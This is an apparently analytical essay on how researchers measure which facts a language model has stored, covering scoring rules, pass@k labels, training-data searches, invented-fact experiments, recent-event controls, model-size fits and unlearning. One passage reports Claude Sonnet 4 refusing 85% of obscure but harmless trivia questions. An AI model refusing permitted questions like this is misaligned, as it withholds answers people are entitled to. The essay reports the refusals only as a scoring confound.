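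| Extraction, then substring match | Whether "Oasis" appears in the answer stated with most confidence | Wrong |
| A judge asked if the reply contains the reference | Whether "Oasis" is mentioned | Right |
| A judge asked if the reply is correct | Whether the model chose Oasis | Wrong |

The reply is wrong, but exact match rejects it only because it rejects every reply of this form, including the correct "Some people say The Stone Roses, but it was Oasis." A judge that assesses correctness should reject the first reply and accept the second. It can also accept "the Gallagher brothers' band", which the matching rules reject.

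How strictly a model judge scores depends as much on its instructions as on its ability. Jiang and colleagues use a judge only when substring matching finds no match, and it checks only whether the reply contains a reference answer. Substring matching can also go wrong, since "not true" contains "true", so they removed yes-or-no questions from their training data. They report that their lenient rule agreed with human judgments on 96.4% of the samples they checked, compared with 15.8% for exact match. The low figure for exact match suggests that most of the replies were full sentences.

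Even the term "exact match" can be ambiguous. Sun and colleagues define it strictly for evaluation, but they wrote that when they used it as the training reward, their model learned to give very long answers that were more likely to include the correct one. A strict rule would have given those answers no reward, so the training reward must have accepted replies that merely contained the reference answer.

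### One answer or ten

The researcher then has to turn the scored answers into a label. The table shows the chance that each of four invented questions is labeled "known" under each of three rules, given the model's true solve rate.

| Solve rate | One answer, correct | At least five of ten correct | At least one of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 83% | over 99% |
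| 0.30 | 30% | 15% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 5% | under 1% | 40% |

AdaSearch uses the middle rule to label training questions, and pass@10 uses the last. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these four kinds of question, the model would score 46%, 50% or 84%, depending on the rule.

The first two percentages are close, but the labels behind them are not equally reliable. If each label is based on one answer, a question the model solves 60% of the time gets different labels on two attempts 48% of the time. If the label instead depends on getting at least five of ten answers right, this falls to 28%. One answer per question is therefore enough to estimate a model's average score on a large benchmark, but not to label individual questions reliably.

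Small differences in the threshold also change the labels. AdaSearch requires a solve rate of at least 0.5, while Calderon and colleagues require more than 0.5. With ten answers, the stricter threshold requires six correct instead of five, which lowers the chance of a "known" label for the second question from 83% to 63%.

The solve rate depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so most solve rates are close to 0 or 1. A higher temperature makes less probable answers more common, which can raise pass@10 even as it lowers the share of single answers that are correct.

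### What to report

For another researcher to reproduce a closed-book score, a report needs to state:

- The exact model, including whether it is a Base or Instruct version and any further training. *R²-Searcher* (2026), for example, uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for its untrained baselines and the Base version for those trained with reinforcement learning.
- Whether the model reasons before answering, how much reasoning it may use, and what happens if it runs out of tokens.
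- The full prompt, including any examples, the answer format it asks for, and whether it invites the model to abstain.
- The dataset, the number of questions, any that the researchers removed, and any rewording.
- The number of answers per question and the sampling settings. Ma and Hewitt used a temperature of 0.6 for two models and 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. They couldn't set it for GPT-5.2, so they report its reasoning effort, which was medium.
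- How a program finds the final answer, the precise matching rule, and the name and prompt of any judge.
- How abstentions and partly correct answers count.
- The threshold for a "known" label, including whether a score exactly on the threshold passes.
- Whether the researchers measured each figure themselves or took it from another paper.

*Search-E1* (2026) is a good example of the last point. Its appendix lists the source of each baseline and separates results from the original papers, reproductions by other teams, and the researchers' own runs. It also notes that an earlier version used a score of 0.385 for one Search-R1 model, when the same paper reported 0.396 for a different training method.

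Publishing the model's full replies is better still, because other researchers can rescore them under a different rule. With the replies behind the 0.032, anyone could count how many contained the right answer.

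## How can the proxy be checked against something independent?

Other researchers can rescore a model's published replies, but rescoring can't show whether the model had stored a fact or guessed it. That requires evidence from outside the test, such as passage completion or classifiers on the model's internal activations. Researchers can also search the model's training data, invent facts and control which ones it is trained on, compare its score with its size, alter its weights, or check whether letting it search improves its answers.

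### Searching the training data

A model is unlikely to have stored a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, used this idea to judge what Pythia-12B should know. Pythia is an open model, and anyone can search the 207 billion tokens it was trained on. The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and called a question "answerable" if a single training document contained enough information to answer it. They searched in two stages:

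1. They retrieved documents that contained both the reference answer and the main names in the question. A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, read up to 100 of them and decided whether any was sufficient.
2. If the judge rejected them all, it read the ten passages closest in meaning to the question.

Of the 11,266 test questions, 10,672 (94.7%) were answerable. The researchers prompted Pythia to answer or say "I don't know", and it got 31% of the answerable questions right, as scored by exact match.

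Pythia had probably stored some of the other facts without being able to produce them, and exact match probably rejected some correct answers. But Pythia must also have been trained on many facts without retaining them, since models often fail to learn facts that appear in only a few documents. A search of the training data can't separate these cases, because it shows only what the model could have learned. At best, it gives an upper limit on the share of facts encoded.

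Kusuma and colleagues use their labels to criticize an earlier test, which counted a question as answerable only if the model got it right every time. They report that 94.7% of the questions that failed this test were answerable. The same share of their whole test set is answerable. If the figure comes from that set, questions chosen at random would have given the same result, so failing the earlier test gave no information about whether the fact was in the training data. This is probably because Pythia answers hardly any question correctly every time, so nearly all the questions failed.

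The labels also contain errors. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82.8% of the documents they checked, while the annotators agreed with each other on 89.5%. One mistaken "yes" is enough to label a question answerable. If the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each unsuitable document, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of 100 unsuitable documents about 87% of the time. The search can also miss a document that states the fact in unusual words, so an answerable question may be labeled unanswerable.

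The 594 unanswerable questions could have provided an estimate of g, the success rate on facts that a model hasn't encoded. The reported precision and recall imply that Pythia declined only about 220 questions in all, so it must have answered at least 370 of the 594. But Kusuma and colleagues were measuring honesty, so they scored every answer to these questions as wrong, even if it matched the reference. Anyone who has the replies could still estimate g by counting the matches.

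### Inventing the facts

Researchers can control what a model has read by making the facts up. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which a model learned one part of a set of synthetic facts through further pretraining, while the researchers held the other part back. They then trained the model on questions about both parts, in varying proportions, to study how training on new facts leads to hallucination. A test of the proxy would have to omit this last step so that the second part stayed unseen. The model's success rate on the first part would then estimate r, the share of encoded facts that it recalls, and its success rate on the second would estimate g. Researchers would still have to check that the model had stored the first part, for example by having it complete the passages it read.

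A model can guess some answers even when the facts are invented, so the questions also need to be tested without giving the model those facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, write documents about them in five styles, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries, and write questions about the documents. They then had GPT-4o try each question without the document and marked those it couldn't answer, so they could leave out the guessable ones.

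Llama and Gemma models trained on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text improved on the questions. But some results suggested that the models might be relying on the general character of the fictional data instead of individual facts. A model that has learned what kinds of names and dates GPT-4o tends to invent could guess better about events it has never read about. The withheld facts should therefore come from the same source as the others, so that g includes such guesses.

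An estimate of r from one kind of training text also may not hold for another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models improved least when trained on plain lists of the invented facts, and more when trained on the varied documents.

Testing models on invented facts can also show where the proxy counts something as known that the model didn't store. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained four models on facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 243 such pairs, the training never included the combined question, which asks where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They usually answered the combined questions correctly with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one. The proxy would label the combined facts "known", although no training text stated them.

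The same researchers warn that artificial training can also cause failures that ordinary pretraining wouldn't. A low score on invented facts may therefore be due more to how the researchers taught those facts than to the model.

### Asking about recent events

Questions about events after a model's training data ends can serve as a negative control when researchers can't retrain the model. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) generates such questions automatically from Wikidata entries added or changed between two dates. It has 300 questions from May to August 2025, and another 300 from September to December 2021, which the models had a chance to learn. The table shows exact-match scores with a chain of thought and no search, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

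| Model | 2021 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% | 7.1% |

If the models couldn't have stored the 2025 answers, the last column is an estimate of g. The estimate is low but not zero. Among the Qwen models it rises with size, so a researcher shouldn't measure g on a small model and apply it to a large one.

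However, a new Wikidata entry doesn't always record a new fact. For example, someone may add an old bridge to the database in 2025. One of the benchmark's example questions is which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. Cristiano Ronaldo had played for all three by 2023, so a model trained in 2024 could have stored the answer. Some of the 7.1% may therefore reflect knowledge.

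The 2025 questions were also harder than the 2021 ones, even when the model didn't have to rely on memory. With retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 14B scored 52.8% on the 2021 questions and 26.6% on the 2025 ones. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that difficulty may explain part of the drop. If the 2021 questions are also easier to guess, an estimate of g from the 2025 questions may be too low for them.

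The format of the questions matters even more. These questions have no answer options, whereas Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked models multiple-choice questions about very recent news. The models correctly answered 69–79% of the questions they chose to answer.

### Comparing scores with model size

Storing more facts takes more parameters, so if closed-book scores reflect stored facts, they should rise with the number of parameters, which developers publish for open models. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from general knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of computer scientists with few citations.

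Li tried to exclude answers that a model could derive, so he removed questions that a rule could answer, such as arithmetic on years or the systematic naming of chemical elements. Questions about when an institution was founded require the exact year, since the century is often easy to guess. Questions about a computer scientist ask for the person's subfield and a paper, system, institution or co-author. A model gets half a mark for the subfield alone, though, so it can still gain a little by guessing. Of the 345 researchers in the set, 62 work in computer security, so a model that always gave that answer would get about 9% of the marks on these questions.

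After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li fitted the line

A = α · log₁₀ N + β

to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A is the average score over the seven levels and N is the number of parameters in billions. The slope α was 0.159, so a model ten times as large scored about 16 points higher. The line explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). When Li used it in reverse, to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% prediction interval extended to about three times the estimate and down to about a third of it.

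Another result suggests that Li's questions test stored knowledge more than reasoning. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points per month of release date. On Li's questions, the gain was about 0.1 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. If Li's questions rewarded better reasoning, newer models should have scored higher on them too.

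But the score also depends on how willing a model is to answer, because Li gives no credit for refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the fifth level of obscurity, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. On Li's line relating score to size, the gap of 21.5 points corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. Li therefore treats the size estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

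The standard prompt asks for a direct, concise answer, but Li also compared 30 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the score of 18 models, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. It helped most at the middle levels and not at all on the most obscure questions, which fits the view that thinking improves recall but can't supply facts the model never stored. The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0. On Li's line, thinking makes DeepSeek look 12 times larger, although its number of parameters stays the same.

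Part of the good fit comes from the way Li chose the questions. He used six models of increasing size to set the levels. A question belongs to level three, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. He dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which he took as a sign of ambiguity. Scores therefore rise with size partly because of how he selected the questions. The selection also discards many of the questions on which the proxy may have failed, either because the smaller model guessed correctly or because the larger one couldn't recall a fact it had stored.

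Li checked the fit by leaving out one model at a time and refitting the line, but this doesn't correct for how the questions were selected. SimpleQA is a better check because its questions were chosen without using Li's six models. Scores on it also track model size closely (R² = 0.904), though Li had scores for only ten models.

In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-analysed the first version of the study and flagged 131 of its 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. That version also penalized wrong answers, and its code replaced negative scores at any level with zero, although the study's paper stated the opposite.

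In his reply, Li listed the results of several scoring choices. When he used all the open models, R² stayed between 0.78 and 0.92, but the estimated size of GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 8.8 trillion parameters. Two choices with similar R² values, 0.908 and 0.878, gave estimates of 7.6 and 3.1 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty and now reports intervals.

Even a perfect fit across models wouldn't validate the labels on single questions. The formula for a model's score can be rearranged as

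A = g + e·(r − g).

If r and g are the same for every model, the score is a straight-line function of e, the share of facts encoded. Suppose r is 0.5 and g is 0.1. A model that has encoded none scores 10%, one that has encoded half scores 30%, and one that has encoded them all scores 50%. The score tracks storage perfectly, yet half of all encoded facts get the label "unknown". A good fit therefore supports using scores to rank models by how much they store, as long as they recall and guess about equally well. It doesn't show whether a model needs to search for a particular fact.

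### Removing a fact from the weights

A model can mention a fact in its chain of thought without using it to reach the answer. Deleting the sentence from the chain isn't a good test, because the model can still draw on its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the weights instead:

1. They had a model answer a multiple-choice question with a chain of thought, and split the chain into sentences.
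2. They took a copy of the model and trained it to make one of the sentences less probable. They adjusted only the parts of the network that earlier studies had linked to stored facts.
3. They asked the copy for a direct answer to the original question.
4. They repeated this for every sentence, starting with a fresh copy each time.

A chain was counted as faithful, meaning that it reflected knowledge the model had used, if any copy changed its answer. Across four models and four datasets, 22% to 71% of the questions met this criterion.

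The researchers also asked each copy 20 other questions from the same dataset, to check that they hadn't simply damaged the models. On average, 95% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and accuracy on the MMLU exam questions hardly changed. But small side effects add up when one changed answer in several attempts is enough to count. On one dataset, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept 96.1% of its other answers, and a typical chain had about five sentences. If the effects were independent, the answer to an unrelated question would change at least once in five attempts 18% of the time. The reported rate on that dataset was 69%, so side effects of this size would explain only part of it. They may be larger on the tested question, though, because the removed text is on the same subject.

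Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects directly in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They had models unlearn either irrelevant knowledge or text with shuffled words, and still obtained substantial faithfulness scores. These controls also helped explain why scores differ between models of different sizes and chains of different lengths. A longer chain gives researchers more chances to disturb the answer by accident.

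Tutek and colleagues found that answers changed more often when the model unlearned a reasoning step more thoroughly, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that the chains were faithful. General damage to the model could produce the same correlation, so a fairer measure would subtract the rate at which answers change after the model unlearns something irrelevant.

Even with that correction, the method tests something narrower than the proxy. Tutek and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. This excludes the disputed questions, where reasoning recovered a fact that a direct answer missed. A changed answer also doesn't show that the model had stored the answer itself. If unlearning removes the fact that Elvis Presley sang "Heartbreak Hotel", the model may give a different birth year for the song's singer, even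 if it had stored the year only as a fact about Presley. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the answer.

### Predicting whether search will help

The developer of a search agent cares more about whether a search would improve an answer than about where the answer came from. If the labels are useful, searching should help a lot on "unknown" questions and very little on "known" ones.

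*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the "unknown" questions. The researchers removed chemistry questions that could be answered from memory, then tested eleven models on the rest, which require up to four facts. The models answered with no documents, with exactly the paragraphs they needed, or by searching repeatedly as they reasoned.

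On the remaining questions, giving models the right paragraphs raised accuracy substantially. Repeated searching raised it further, by as much as 25.6 points for one model. Failure without documents was therefore a good sign that documents would help, but how much they helped depended on how the model received them. The main comparison provides little evidence about "known" questions, because the researchers had set out to remove them.

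*LIVESEARCHBENCH* includes a comparison without such a filter, on six older benchmarks, but it compares pass@k without search to the accuracy of a single answer with search, so the models without search get k attempts instead of one. As k grows, they often catch up or move ahead. The paper suggests that search sometimes brings in distracting or outdated text.

That may be true, but the same result can occur when search does no harm. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time without search and 50% of the time with it. Its pass@10 without search is 89%, which looks like a 39-point advantage over a single answer with search. If it also had ten attempts with search, it would be right at least once 99.9% of the time. An agent normally has to give one answer, so this model should search.

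A fair test also needs new answers without search, collected after the questions are labelled. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without search. If a researcher labels a question "known" after one correct answer and then tests it with search, the model will get about 40% of the "known" questions wrong and about 60% of the "unknown" questions right. Search will appear to have caused both changes, although it made no difference.

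To avoid this, the researcher can label the questions with one set of answers and then collect new ones, both with and without search. If accuracy on the "known" questions went from 85% without search to 83% with it, and on the "unknown" ones from 10% to 45%, the labels would be a good basis for deciding when to search. They still wouldn't show which facts the model had stored, because the model may have worked out some of the answers. Search can also fail to help because the search engine doesn't find the right page.

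### Correcting a score

An evaluator who has measured r and g can use them to estimate how many facts a model has encoded. Solving the formula for e gives

e = (A − g) / (r − g),

provided that r is larger than g. Here is how this would work for an invented model:

1. The evaluator teaches the model 400 invented facts and confirms that it can complete the passages that state them. The model then answers 320 of 400 questions about these facts correctly, so r is 0.80.
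2. The model answers 40 of 400 questions about similar facts that it never read, so g is 0.10.
3. With the same prompt and scoring, it answers 520 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, so A is 0.52.

Using the values for Model 1 from the earlier comparison of two models that both scored 52%, the estimate is e = 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. Model 2 had an r of 0.55 and a g of 0.25, so its estimate is e = 0.27/0.30 = 0.90. The evaluator has to measure r and g separately for each model, because using Model 1's values for Model 2 would give 0.60 instead of 0.90.

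The estimate also shows how often an "unknown" label is wrong. Among the questions a model answers incorrectly, the share whose facts it has encoded is e·(1 − r)/(1 − A), which is 25% for Model 1 and 84% for Model 2. This share is an average, so it can't be used to identify which questions were mislabeled.

The formula is unreliable when r and g are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If the three measurements are independent, the standard error of e is approximately

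SE(e) = √[SE(A)² + e²·SE(r)² + (1 − e)²·SE(g)²] / (r − g).

For Model 1, with the numbers of questions above, the standard error is 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.66. If r is 0.45, g is 0.35 and A is 0.41, the estimate is again 0.60, but the standard error is 0.24 and the interval runs from 0.14 to above 1. Yes-or-no questions can cause this problem because guesses often succeed, and pass@k with a large k can cause it by pushing both r and g towards 1.

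More questions reduce that kind of error, but they don't help if r and g differ between the invented facts and the benchmark. The table shows three cases, ignoring sampling error.

| Case | True e, r and g on the benchmark | Values used for r and g | Score | Estimated e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values transfer | 0.60, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| The invented facts are easier to recall | 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
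| The invented facts are harder to guess | 0.30, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The second case could easily arise if the model was recently trained on the invented facts in dozens of phrasings, but the real ones appeared only a few times, far apart in its training data. In the last two cases, the estimates are almost the same, although one model has encoded 80% of the facts and the other 30%. Both estimates look plausible, so the evaluator would have no sign of an error, as there would be if an estimate fell below 0 or above 1.

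Evaluators usually can't teach facts to a closed model, so they can't measure r this way. They can still measure g with questions about recent events and set r to 1, which gives the lowest possible value of e:

e ≥ (A − g) / (1 − g).

Qwen2.5 14B's scores on *LIVESEARCHBENCH* give (0.218 − 0.071)/(1 − 0.071), or about 0.16. If the model guesses equally well on both sets of questions, it has encoded at least 16% of the answers to the 2021 questions. If the 2021 questions are easier to guess, the true minimum is lower.
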